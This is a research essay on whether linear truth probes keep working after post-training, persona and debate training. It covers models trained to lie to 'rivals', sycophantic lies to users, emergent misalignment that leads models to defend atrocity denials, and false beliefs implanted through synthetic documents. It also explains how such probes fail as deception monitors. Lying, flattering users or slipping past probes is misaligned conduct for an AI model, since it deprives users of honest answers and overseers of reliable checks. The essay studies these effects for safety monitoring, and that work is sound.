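Harmfulness probes may also survive fine-tuning more easily than truth probes. On the second benchmark, the probe for base Llama had an AUROC of only 0.669, and a classifier given only the text reached 0.640. A probe that largely tracks alarming words relies on features that almost any fine-tuning would preserve. A truth probe works only if the model retrieves the relevant fact, because the wording of a statement like "The city of Baghdad is in China" doesn't show that it is false.

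Tsatsos also cites a case in which a similar transfer failed. Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on base models and applied them to the chat versions. For Mistral-7B, this worked almost as well as training on the chat model itself, but for a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the autoencoders reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

### Why a large angle can matter so little

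The cosine rule in the earlier worked example assumes that activations spread equally in every direction. When they don't, a rotation can be almost harmless. For example, if the average true and false activations are 3 units apart along one axis, and fine-tuning adds a gap of 2 units along a second axis, the truth direction turns by 34 degrees, a cosine of 0.83. But the frozen probe uses only the first axis, where the gap is still 3 units.

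How much the frozen probe misses depends on the noise along the second axis. If the activations in each class have a standard deviation of 1 along both axes, a refitted probe can combine the two gaps for a separation of √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. The frozen probe achieves 83% of that, matching the cosine rule. If the standard deviation along the second axis is 4 instead, the new gap adds little. The best possible separation is then √(3² + (2/4)²), or about 3.04, and the frozen probe achieves 99% of it.

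Something like this may explain why Tsatsos's frozen probes kept more separation in the distilled models than the angles predicted. But the evidence for the extra separation is weak, because it comes from four model families (p = 0.035), and among the chat models the probes kept more separation than predicted in two families and less in the other two.

There is better evidence that the plain cosine is a poor guide. Ying and colleagues compared probes for different kinds of truth within Llama-3.3-70B, and asked how well the angle between two probes predicts whether one works on the other's statements. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in AUROC. They then weighted it by how much the activations vary in each direction:

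cos_Σ(w, v) = wᵀΣv / (√(wᵀΣw) √(vᵀΣv))

Here w and v are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The weighted cosine explained 98%. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, which is a more natural measure than an angle. The activations vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions in an 8,192-dimensional space, and much of what enters the ordinary cosine therefore has almost no effect on the scores. Ying and colleagues compared probes within one model, but the same measure would suit comparing truth probes before and after advocacy training.

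The reinforcement-learning models that Tsatsos left out can't be used to test any of this, because their directions had barely moved either. The harmfulness direction rotated by less than 3 degrees (a cosine of at least 0.999), and the frozen probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002.

### Which stage of training turns a direction

Comparing a base model with its finished chat version can't show which stage of training caused a rotation. Checkpoints of the OLMo 3 models are available from each stage, so the stages can be compared separately. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed the direction that separates prompts that look like a test from those that look like real use. They computed it from 16 pairs of prompts with matched content. In each pair, one prompt was addressed to a model "talking to a real user" and the other to a model talking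 to an evaluator.

Supervised fine-tuning turned the truth direction about 44 degrees away from the base model's in the 7-billion-parameter model and about 34 degrees in the 32-billion one (cosines of 0.72 and 0.83). After that it barely changed, and the directions from supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final reasoning model were all within about 4 degrees of each other (cosines of at least 0.998). Probe accuracy also rose after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. Heidari and colleagues fitted a new probe at each stage, so they didn't test whether the base model's probe would still work after fine-tuning.

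Training may not explain all of this pattern. The directions all come from the same 16 pairs, so any quirks of those pairs raise the cosines between stages. The probes also read the last token of a prompt in each model's chat format, which is rare in a base model's training data, so part of the gap between the base model and the rest may come from formatting. Poulis and colleagues found large formatting effects when they added an instruction to the prompt, though on arithmetic statements their original probes lost only some of their accuracy.

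If truth directions follow the same pattern, I expect that the imitation stage of training turned the truth direction in Arnesen and colleagues' debater more than the rewarded stage did, but by less than 34 degrees. The imitation stage was supervised, like the stage that turned OLMo's direction most, while the rewarded stage used a form of DPO, which barely turned OLMo's direction. I expect a turn of less than 34 degrees because the debater started from an Instruct model that had already learned to chat, and learning to write debate speeches is probably a smaller change than learning to chat.

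The OLMo experiments also show that a direction can stay almost the same while its effect on the output changes. Heidari and colleagues added the direction to the activations and measured how often the model then wrote about being tested. In the smaller model, the effect grew with each stage of training. In the larger one, it was strongest in the base model, weaker after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and partly recovered in the reasoning model. These effects differed even though the cosines were above 0.998, so a stable truth direction wouldn't show that an advocate still uses it to the same extent.

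### Lies told to please a user

Plain statements may be the easiest case. Ying and colleagues also studied sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. They asked a model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding an invented biography in which the user claims expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and states a preferred answer. If the model switched to that answer, they counted the reply as a lie. The comparison cases used the same biography and question, but the model kept its original answer.

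Probes fitted to ordinary truths, such as definitions and empirical facts, had an AUROC of 0.74 on these replies in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion one. By the earlier Gaussian formula, the separation fell from about 0.9 standard deviations to between 0.3 and 0.45. The general direction described earlier still detected sycophantic lies, so the chat models evidently still contained the information, but it was less aligned with the direction for plain facts than in the base models.

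I find this result the most worrying for advocacy training. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. They fitted and tested their probes within each model, so the drop shows that post-training can make a model's representations of two kinds of truth less alike when one of them involves going along with somebody. It doesn't show that a probe fitted before post-training fails afterward.

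Evidence from circuits is consistent with this. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the attention heads of base and Instruct Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions in which the prompt asserts a wrong answer. The heads that retrieve the right answer had nearly the same effect in both models. The ten heads that most strongly carry the stated opinion had, on average, more than twice the effect in the Instruct model (0.116 against 0.051). The base model already had this mechanism, and post-training made the model respond more strongly to an answer it was given.

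An advocate also finds its answer in the prompt and earns its reward by going along with it. The easiest change might again be to amplify the heads that carry the assigned answer and leave retrieval unchanged. A truth probe would then still perform well on plain statements, because those statements come with no assigned answer.

### Rewards for correct answers and rewards for winning

All these comparisons are limited because ordinary post-training, unlike advocacy training, mostly rewards correct or helpful answers, so the model still has a use for whatever separates true from false. Du and colleagues' truth probes could have kept working after post-training for two reasons. Fine-tuning may rarely disturb a direction it doesn't target, in which case models trained as advocates should keep their truth directions too. Or post-training may have protected the direction by rewarding the model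 for using it, in which case a judge that rewards false answers as readily as true ones would remove some of that protection.

The same ambiguity applies to harmfulness in chat models, because their training rewards them for noticing harmful requests. The distilled models are slightly better evidence for the first explanation, because they learned by imitating a reasoning model's output, which presumably gave them less practice at recognising harm, and the frozen probes still worked on them. But those probes partly tracked wording, and none of the OLMo or distillation experiments measured truth.

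Testing the second explanation requires training that rewards wrong answers. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fine-tuned five models on incorrect responses and fitted probes to separate honest from dishonest conditions. The best probes on the original models had AUROCs of 0.725 to 0.838, and fine-tuning raised these by 0.162 to 0.275. For four of the five models, the probes fitted after fine-tuning also reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on a different set of questions.

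That result is the opposite of what erosion would produce, but it isn't good evidence that a truth direction became stronger. The researchers point out that the probes may have picked up traces of the fine-tuning itself. A probe can detect a model's dishonest mode without identifying which statements are false, just as it can detect a debate speech without identifying whether the speech is right.

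A study of advocates would therefore need to test its probes on claims from the model's own speeches as well as on plain facts. Researchers could check each claim against the story, then compare how well a probe fitted to city statements works before and after training. If its AUROC held on the cities and fell on the speeches, while a probe fitted to both still worked, advocacy training would have had the same effect that chat training seems to have had on sycophantic lies. Anyone using the original probe to monitor debates would miss more false claims, even though the truth direction for plain statements was intact.

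## Training models to speak for false beliefs

In the closest published experiment to advocacy training, Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to play Charles Darwin and 14 other characters from the past, then applied truth probes to the models. A model playing Darwin, like one arguing for a false answer, must speak for claims it would normally reject. The researchers found that a model can learn to speak for someone with false beliefs while hardly changing how it represents those beliefs, but that some other kinds of fine-tuning change the representation considerably.

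### Playing Darwin and giving bad medical advice

Historical characters are useful because researchers know which of the characters' beliefs were false and can be confident that the model has learned the correct facts. For each character, Sturgeon and colleagues generated 120 false statements the character would have accepted (for Darwin, that the aether exists) and 120 matched false statements the character would have rejected (that the Sun orbits the Earth). Two more sets contain true statements, such as natural selection, which Darwin believed in, and continental drift, which he would have rejected.

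They compared three kinds of training, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

- Persona fine-tuning used 300 questions with answers in character, written by Claude Sonnet 4. All the characters got the same questions, such as "Who are you?" and "What is a smell that takes you back somewhere?"
- Open Character Training started from a short written description of the character's voice and worldview. DPO taught the model to prefer replies in character to its own ordinary replies, and the model then trained on introspective descriptions of itself as the character.
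- The third kind of training used 7,049 examples of bad medical advice and no historical character. Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data like this can make a model broadly harmful, an effect that Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. The test statements covered 13 subjects, including denials of historical atrocities and ordinary facts.

The personas shared one set of questions, which had to suit both Herodotus and Alan Turing and so couldn't contain much about the aether. Persona fine-tuning therefore mostly taught the model to speak in a persona's voice and rarely made it assert the false claims used in the tests.

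The table gives the calibrated lift for Llama, on the scale from false (0) to true (1), and the results of the challenge and reasoning tests described earlier, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged:

| Training | Calibrated lift | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
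| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning succeeded as role-play, with the model identifying itself as the character in 98% of its answers to questions about its identity. But it gave up most of the character's false beliefs under mild pressure. In Sturgeon and colleagues' example, the model playing Darwin asserts that the aether exists. When told that many experts disagree, it replies that it is not a physicist and shouldn't have spoken with such certainty. The model trained on bad medical advice, by contrast, repeats its defence of Pol Pot almost word for word when challenged.

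The three lifts in the table are less comparable than they look. The figure for Open Character Training is the gap, at layer 30, between falsehoods the character would accept and ones it would reject. The figure for emergent misalignment comes from layer 56 and covers only the two subjects that moved most, atrocity denial and endorsement of the people responsible. The 56% defend rate covers all 13 subjects, across which the average lift is about 0.11. The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates even on ordinary facts, where the lift was only 0.01, so much of this behavior must have another cause.

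Darwin's retraction is also weaker evidence than it seems. The instructions for writing his training answers describe him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so the model may back down simply because that fits the character. In advocacy training, by contrast, a judge is likely to reward a model for standing by its claims, so a high defend rate afterward would be little evidence of how the model represents them.

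The probe scores and the behaviour agree to some extent. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the persona models' defend rate rose from about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average probe score to 27% for those one standard deviation above it. The defend rate was 65% for true statements that the character believed, but only 0.5% for falsehoods that the character would have rejected.

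### How much comes from the prompt

Telling the original model to be Darwin changes the probe's output without any training. At layer 56 of Llama, with only a system prompt, the original probe's raw scores differed by 0.86 between falsehoods the character would accept and ones the character would reject. After persona fine-tuning, the difference was 0.93 when tested with the same kind of prompt. Most of the fine-tuned model's difference could therefore come from the prompt rather than the change in weights.

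The same confound would affect a study of debaters, because a prompt that assigns the model an answer might raise the probe's score for that answer even in the original model. To isolate the effect of training, a researcher would need to compare the original and trained models under the same assignment, and again on plain statements with no assignment.

The model can also represent "what this character would say" separately from "what is true". Sturgeon and colleagues fitted another probe in Llama to distinguish the two kinds of falsehood. It was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). A debater might similarly represent "the answer I have to defend" along its own direction. If it does, training could make that direction much more influential without changing the model's representation of truth.

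### A character or a worldview

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning steers the model toward a character it already contains, whereas training on bad medical advice changes the model's worldview. If so, the effect of advocacy training depends on which of the two it resembles. A debater that treats its assignment as a role should keep its truth direction, and the falsehoods it defends should barely move along that direction. If training changed its worldview, claims unrelated to the debates could move as well.

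The best evidence for the distinction comes from a control for the amount of training. The researchers trained models to play Ada Lovelace with the same settings and number of examples as the misaligned models. For Llama, the results were:

| Examples | Training | Calibrated lift | Defends | Reasons from the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | Character | −0.03 | 1.7% | 31.7% |
| 4,000 | Bad medical advice | +0.18 | 49.2% | 90.0% |
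| 7,049 | Character | +0.17 | 3.3% | 25.8% |
| 7,049 | Bad medical advice | +0.44 | 45.8% | 90.8% |

The quantity of data doesn't explain the difference in behaviour, because the difference is large at both sizes and appears in Qwen3-8B too. The lifts are noisier. In Qwen3-8B, the character training gave a slightly larger lift than the medical advice at 4,000 examples, and the last row's +0.44 is well above the +0.28 in the main results for the same amount of data. The control also covers only one character and doesn't use Open Character Training, which produced the most committed characters.

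The evidence from rotation is weaker. Sturgeon and colleagues contrast a cosine of 0.97 between the old and new truth probes after persona fine-tuning with one of 0.58 after emergent misalignment. But the first comes from layer 30 and the second from layer 56. Figures elsewhere in their paper allow a comparison at the same layer:

| Training | Layer | Cosine | Angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona fine-tuning | 30 | 0.97 | 14° |
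| Persona fine-tuning | 56 | 0.82 | 35° |
| Emergent misalignment | 56 | 0.58 | 55° |
| Open Character Training | 56 | 0.40 | 66° |

At layer 56, persona fine-tuning also rotated the probe by 35 degrees, about as far as distillation rotated the harmfulness direction in Tsatsos's models. Open Character Training rotated the probe further than emergent misalignment did. The size of the rotation therefore doesn't track how far the false claims moved towards true. Without control directions, we also can't tell how much of the rotation is specific to truth.

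These rotations don't seem to have weakened the truth direction for plain facts. Probes refitted to the persona models were 96% accurate in cross-validation, the same as the original probe. In the misaligned models, the refitted probes' AUROC stayed close to the original models' across the layers and levelled off at a similarly high value. This is the most reassuring result for advocacy training, because refitted probes could still separate ordinary truths from falsehoods even in a model that had begun to represent some atrocity denials as more true.

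The increase from emergent misalignment also appears with either probe. In Llama, the score for atrocity denials rose by 0.48 with the original probe and reference averages, and by 0.29 on the refitted scale. The refitted figure is a better guide to the change specific to those claims, because a shift in all activations could inflate the 0.48 figure.

Sturgeon and colleagues describe Open Character Training as going part of the way from role-play to a changed worldview. It was designed to install a character, but it also lowered the probe's scores for true statements the character would have rejected, and the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. Persona fine-tuning had no significant effect of this kind on the probe's scores.

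Emergent misalignment might also work by selecting a character. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on bad medical advice using the base version of Qwen3-14B, then added the resulting weight change to the chat version, a procedure they call grafting. At normal strength, the weight change made 0.13% of the chat model's answers misaligned. At three times that strength, it made 15.8% misaligned, close to the 15.0% from training the chat model directly. They conclude that the base model already has what it needs to generalise from bad advice to broad misalignment. That sounds much like the explanation Sturgeon and colleagues give for role-play, with a malicious character in place of Darwin.

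A simpler explanation for much of the contrast may be that persona fine-tuning names the character in a system prompt, so the model can learn to speak that way only when prompted. The bad medical advice appears as ordinary assistant replies, with nothing to mark it as an act. Sturgeon and colleagues cite related work by Tan and colleagues (2025), who found that eliciting an unwanted trait with a prompt during training can suppress it when the prompt is absent. If the prompt makes the difference, debate training should be safer than training on bad medical advice, because its prompts openly assign an answer. One could test this by training a model on bad medical advice with a prompt that asks for bad advice, then probing it without that prompt.

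### Truth as a kind of speaker

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that a model's truth signals partly encode a kind of speaker, which they call a truthful persona. Pre-training text comes from many sources, and those that tend to be accurate share other features, such as a formal style. A model can predict text better by inferring which kind of source it is reading. On this hypothesis, a truth probe partly detects whether a statement is the kind of thing truthful speakers say.

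Two findings led them to this view. Before a model wrote its answer, a probe could predict from the model's activations whether the answer would be truthful, and fine-tuning on one set of facts made models more truthful on unrelated topics. They also trained models on synthetic arithmetic text and found that truthfulness generalised across speakers only when the truthful speakers in the data had enough in common.

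Darwin is a poor test of this hypothesis because he was honest and careful even when he was wrong. Learning to speak for him may not teach a model that it has become unreliable, so a stable truth direction after persona fine-tuning is compatible with Joshi and colleagues' view. A model that gives bad medical advice is much closer to an untruthful speaker, and its truth direction turned further. But Open Character Training turned the direction further still, mostly for characters who were no less sincere than Darwin. Training a model to play a con artist, with the same number of examples as for Darwin, would separate the effect of dishonesty from the effect of error.

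The two accounts make different predictions about a debater that argues both sides:

| | If the debater is playing a role | If truth signals encode a truthful speaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain facts, no debate prompt | Little change | Some loss, even on subjects it never debated |
| Claims inside debate speeches | Little change beyond the prompt's effect | The largest loss |
| Arguing both sides equally | Keeps the effects small | Doesn't prevent the loss |
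| Arguing only for true answers | Little change | Little or no loss |

The third row is the most useful. Balancing the assigned sides may cancel any tendency to represent particular false answers as true, but it doesn't make the debater truthful. The debater learns to sound equally confident and well sourced whichever answer it defends, so its style no longer indicates accuracy. If a truth probe partly relies on the link between style and accuracy, balanced training would weaken the probe. Information about individual facts could survive, because the model can recall where Baghdad is without inferring who is speaking.

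### Training on false documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning is meant to change what a model believes. A researcher picks a false claim, has a language model write thousands of articles and reports in which the claim is true, and fine-tunes the target model on them as if they were ordinary pre-training text. Recipes, textbooks and equipment manuals might all treat 450°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes. The documents don't present the claim as something to say only when playing a character or arguing an assigned position.

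*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how firmly models hold false claims implanted in them. The 24 false facts implanted in Llama 70B varied in plausibility and included a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The models used the facts in indirect reasoning, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget from the temperature of its ovens, and mostly stuck to them when another model disputed them in a debate. Models that had only read the false claims in a prompt also reasoned from them, but tended to abandon them when challenged.

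Truth probes fitted to ordinary facts often classified the implanted claims as true in both cases, so they couldn't distinguish claims the model would defend from claims it would soon drop. This is another reason not to treat a rise in a defended answer's probe score as proof that a debater's beliefs have changed.

The researchers also implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in one model and fitted probes to separate them. The probes correctly identified most implanted falsehoods they hadn't been fitted to. The main exceptions were among invented events from around the end of the model's training data. So the model often still contained information that distinguished implanted falsehoods from implanted truths, even when an ordinary truth probe missed it. The probes may be detecting how well a claim fits with everything else the model has learned. A similar experiment on debaters would fit a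 probe to true and false answers that the model has defended, then test it on other defended answers.

Implanting false claims may also affect unrelated facts. An informal replication trained Llama models of three and eight billion parameters on sets of 40,000 to 80,000 documents, with each set promoting one falsehood. It then measured the average probability that a probe gave to simple true and false statements. In the larger model, the gap between the two averages fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, and refitting the probe didn't remove the effect. Training on neutral dialogues left the gap at 0.88. In the smaller model, even beliefs chosen as unrelated controls shifted.

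The evidence for this apparent weakening is thin. The test had only 40 statements, and the gap between the average probabilities for true and false statements can shrink even when every true statement still ranks above every false one. After the training with the largest effect, true statements still averaged 0.70 in the larger model and false ones 0.03. Training on mathematical reasoning, which promotes no falsehoods, also reduced the gap, to 0.75. Part of the effect could therefore come from training on an unfamiliar kind of text, and debate speeches are also unfamiliar.

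Nutter and colleagues provide a larger test with frozen probes. Their documents describe a fictional AI system called PRISM-4 and its hidden habits, such as promoting itself. They fitted truth probes to the original chat models, trained those models on the documents, and applied the same probes again. The table gives AUROC before and after, averaged over four habits for the first two models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, was trained on one:

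| Model | Plain statements | Statements in chat format | Real against made-up and fictional things |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.98 → 0.90 | 0.84 → 0.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.84 → 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.00 → 1.00 | not reported | not reported |

The perfect starting scores suggest that the probes were fitted to these same plain statements, so the first column probably overstates the probes' accuracy. Even so, Qwen's probe became much worse at telling real people, companies and places from invented ones, while it still separated truths from falsehoods about cities and translations. The model's answers changed in the same way. The probability it gave to Harry Potter being real, averaged over several wordings, rose from 1% to 55%, although the documents had nothing to do with him.

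The frozen probes can't show whether Qwen lost the information or moved it, but a later stage of training provides some evidence. Nutter and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on chat transcripts in which the hidden habit mostly did not appear. After one version of this training, the same frozen probe separated real things from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.91, better than before any document training. That would be surprising if the documents had erased the distinction. It suggests that they had temporarily displaced the activations, perhaps by teaching the model to treat any text it reads as describing a real world.

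The effect also depends on which model is trained. When Nutter and colleagues trained the base model on the same documents and added the resulting weight change to the Qwen chat model, the AUROC for telling real things from invented ones fell only to 0.75. They suspect that training the chat model directly interferes with what it learned in post-training. Arnesen and colleagues' debater started from an Instruct model, so it would be exposed to the same interference.

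Marking the documents as a separate kind of text reduced the damage further. Each document began with a tag that the model was not trained to produce. Frozen probes on plain statements then stayed above 0.99, and Qwen's average belief in made-up things fell from 59% to 28%. The model also showed the intended habit less often, so some of the benefit may have come from weaker learning. Still, the result supports the idea that a clear cue, such as a debate prompt, helps confine what a model learns.

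### Training on wrong answers

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* trained two copies of each architecture, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. A probe then had to tell the two copies apart. It could do this without distinguishing true statements from false ones, so its near-perfect AUROCs provide little evidence about how the models represent truth.

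As a control, the study trained two more copies of the model on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. Linear probes could tell these copies apart with AUROCs of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Fine-tuning evidently leaves differences that a linear probe can detect, whatever the content of the training data.

The honesty direction differs from this fingerprint. The average cosine between them was below 0.05 in every model, and removing the fingerprint increased the honesty probe's log-loss, a measure of error, by only 4 to 23%. But two copies trained on different answers can have their own fingerprint, unrelated to the one left by random subsets. In Llama-3.1-8B, the honesty probe was perfect at layer 1, where the model has had little opportunity to retrieve facts. Rewording the questions lowered the probe's AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59 across the models, close to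 guessing. A direction that tracked truth should have been much less affected by the rewording.

A study of debaters can avoid this problem by giving each model both true and false statements and fitting a probe to that model's internal representations to tell them apart.

### What debate would change

All these experiments differ from debate in which claims the model speaks for, what it learns to write, and how long it trains:

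| Training | Side | What the model learns to write | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona fine-tuning | Always the character's | Short answers in character | 300 examples, three passes |
| Emergent misalignment | Always harmful advice | Bad medical advice | 7,049 examples, one pass |
| False documents, informal replication | Always the same false claim | Articles that assume the claim | 40,000 to 80,000 documents |
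| Arnesen and colleagues' rewarded stage | Both sides of every question | The more convincing of two speeches for the same answer | 15,024 pairs, one pass |

Because the side is fixed, the experiments on characters and documents are a harsher test than balanced debate for the defended falsehoods themselves.

The difference between asserting and arguing may matter as much. Training on a document or an answer given in character raises the probability of every word in it, including the false claim. The stage of debate training that uses rewards mainly reinforces whatever makes one speech more convincing than another for the same answer. The earlier imitation stage is more like the experiments in this section because it trains on whole speeches. A debater also reads an opponent's case for the other answer, whereas a false document usually offers no reason to doubt its claim. Consultancy has no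 opponent, so it is closer to document training.

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised probe scores for denials of historical atrocities, which were among the claims that moved most despite being unrelated to medicine. Training on insecure code, which contains no factual claims of that kind, also raised the score for atrocity denials, by 0.23 in Qwen2.5-14B. A reward for winning debates could likewise affect statements that never appear in a debate, if it teaches the model a general lesson about how to behave.

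Sturgeon and colleagues found that, in Llama, the lift for claims about atrocities grew with heavier emergent misalignment training. It was 0.21 after 4,000 examples, 0.28 after 7,049, and 0.51 after training on three harmful datasets together. In the most heavily trained models, however, the matched factual controls also began to rise, so part of the extra lift reflected a shift of the whole scale rather than a change specific to those claims.

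## What a failed truth probe shows after reward training

Jayabahu reports that deception probes applied outside the domain they were built for fell to a mean AUROC of 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning that never optimised against them. Incidental erosion of everything the probes could detect would not explain this score, because the probes would then rank at random and score about 0.5. An average of 0.376 means that at least one probe ranked mostly backwards, which it can do consistently only if it still detects something related to the right ranking.

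A researcher therefore has to find out what the failed probe was detecting before concluding that a model has lost or hidden the truth. Jayabahu built a small game in which a truth probe fails almost completely, while another linear probe recovers the truth perfectly from the same activations.

### Allies, rivals and labels that agree

The game is a variant of the one described earlier, in which a model reports a secret digit truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. The system prompt gives the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the value, and supplies a code for the reply, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The code changes on every trial, so the model can't succeed by always preferring one letter, and a probe that only detects which letter the model is about to write can't be mistaken for a truth probe.

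Jayabahu trained models on this game with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the original version, the model earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and lost 1 for lying to an ally. It earned 1.5 for lying to a rival and lost 2 for telling a rival the truth. If half the users are allies, always telling the truth averages −0.5 points, always lying averages +0.25, and telling allies the truth and lying to rivals averages +1.25. The reward depends only on the reply, so there is no probe pressure here either.

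| User | Secret digit | Answer the task prescribes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Researchers often fit truth probes where they expect the model to be truthful, which here means on allies. In those two rows, the digit and the prescribed answer are identical, so fitting a probe to detect either one is the same calculation and gives the same weights. Testing the probe on more allies can't show which of the two it detects. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

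With rivals, the digit and the prescribed answer are opposites. Relabelling the same trials by the prescribed answer turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1, so each pair of trials that the probe had ranked correctly now counts as wrong:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the digit

Jayabahu checked this at 751 combinations of model run and layer and found no deviation beyond rounding error. The check tests only the code, because the equation follows from the labels. The equation also means that a truth AUROC of 0.1 and a prescribed-answer AUROC of 0.9 are the same finding, and "the model hides the truth" is one interpretation of it.

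### 0.006 and 1.000 from the same activations

After reward training, Gemma-2-9B lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials, always with the true digit as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the true digit was still perfectly readable after training. The ally-only probe detected the prescribed answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994.

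In four reward-trained models, the final-layer directions of the mixed probe and the ally-only probe had a cosine of 0.53 to 0.59, an angle of 54 to 58 degrees. The mixed probe therefore isn't just the ally-only probe with its sign reversed. A reversed probe would have a cosine of −1 with the original, and it would be right about rivals and wrong about allies.

Ambiguous labels make this kind of failure possible but don't guarantee it. Two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, learned to tell every rival the same value regardless of the digit. Their ally-only probes had the same ambiguous labels, yet scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. The probes failed much more reliably when the models played the game well. The ally-only AUROC at the final layer was 0.056 or lower whenever a model told allies the truth at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time. A well-trained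 debater also follows its assignment almost always, so it probably resembles the models whose probes failed.

The probes failed late in training, mainly in the later layers. Over three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B, the final-layer probe's AUROC was still 1.000 when the model was lying to rivals 90% of the time, but fell below 0.1 as lying became nearly universal. Middle-layer probes remained 86 to 100% accurate at every saved checkpoint. Researchers who probed only the final layer, before and after training, would have reported a total collapse, while those who probed only a middle layer would have found little change.

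A truth probe can fail without reward training. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.000 after reward training and at least 0.985 when a prompt told the model to lie, but the prompted model also lied less reliably. In eight comparisons with other models, the trained and prompted versions both told allies the truth and lied to rivals every time, and the AUROC was 0.000 for both. When a study compares a trained debater with the original model under the same assignment, the original should therefore defend its answers just as reliably.

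### Two perfect probes that disagree

Refitting a probe for each condition can create an apparent change in a similar way. In the earlier example, a refitted probe and a frozen probe both classified held-out allies perfectly, but on the same rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

The refitted probes' scores varied widely between wordings of the instruction to lie, and differences in how often the model lied don't explain this. Two wordings led the model to lie to rivals at almost the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%), yet their refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. Among all pairs of wordings with lying rates within five percentage points of each other, the median gap in AUROC was 0.335 for the refitted probes and 0.025 for the frozen probe.

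If a researcher refits a debater's probe at every checkpoint using only debates in which the model defends the right answer, the probes could shift from detecting truth to detecting which answer the model was assigned, while passing validation each time. The plot of AUROC against training steps would then look like gradual erosion.

### How far the game resembles a debate

The most important limitation is that the prompt states the digit, whereas a debater has to infer the answer from a story. A probe with an AUROC of 1.000 may be detecting a copy of the prompt that the model carries forward, which is less than people usually mean by a representation of truth.

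Jayabahu also tested a version in which the model has to infer the digit. The prompt might say that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the digit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. In a Gemma model prompted to lie, the mixed probe could read a stated digit by layer 4, but for an inferred digit it was at chance up to layer 16 and perfect from layer 24. At layers 8 and 16, other probes could already read perfectly which queue was longer and which way the rule ran. The delay therefore suggests that the mixed probe was detecting something the model had computed, rather than combining those two facts itself.

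However, this model lied to only 55% of rivals and gave allies the right digit only 73% of the time, and its ally-only probe fell no lower than 0.374. Three attempts to teach the inferred version by reward failed. Reliable lying learned from reward, a failed probe and a perfectly readable truth have therefore appeared together only when the prompt contains the answer.

The mixed probe also used more data than the ally-only probe, 700 examples versus about 350, and Jayabahu didn't compare them at equal sizes. Some of the mixed probe's advantage could come from the extra data, although more ally examples alone couldn't remove the ambiguity. The records don't include the mixed probe's AUROC on held-out allies, which is needed to confirm that it works for both groups. Because Jayabahu didn't reproduce the earlier fall to 0.376, that failure may have had a different cause, such as real drift in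 the representations.

### Four kinds of answer in a debate

The same ambiguity arises in a debate with one true and one false answer. Suppose that a family in a story is travelling to make money, and that the false answer says they are missionaries. A researcher gives the model its assignment, shows it a neutral sentence stating one of the answers, and records the activations at the full stop. There are four cases:

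| | Answer assigned to the debater | Answer assigned to the opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True answer | Defended truth (debater is on the right side) | Attacked truth (debater is on the wrong side) |
| False answer | Defended falsehood (debater is on the wrong side) | Attacked falsehood (debater is on the right side) |

If the researcher fits a probe only on debates in which the model is assigned the true answer, the probe may be detecting the assignment instead of truth. Such a probe would rank the answers backwards in debates where the model is assigned the false answer.

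Fitting the probe only on defended answers keeps the assignment constant, but an answer is then true exactly when the debater is on the right side. The model could represent being on the right side separately from truth, for instance as how easy its case is to argue. A probe that detects this would rank attacked answers backwards, because a debater attacking an answer is on the right side when the answer is false.

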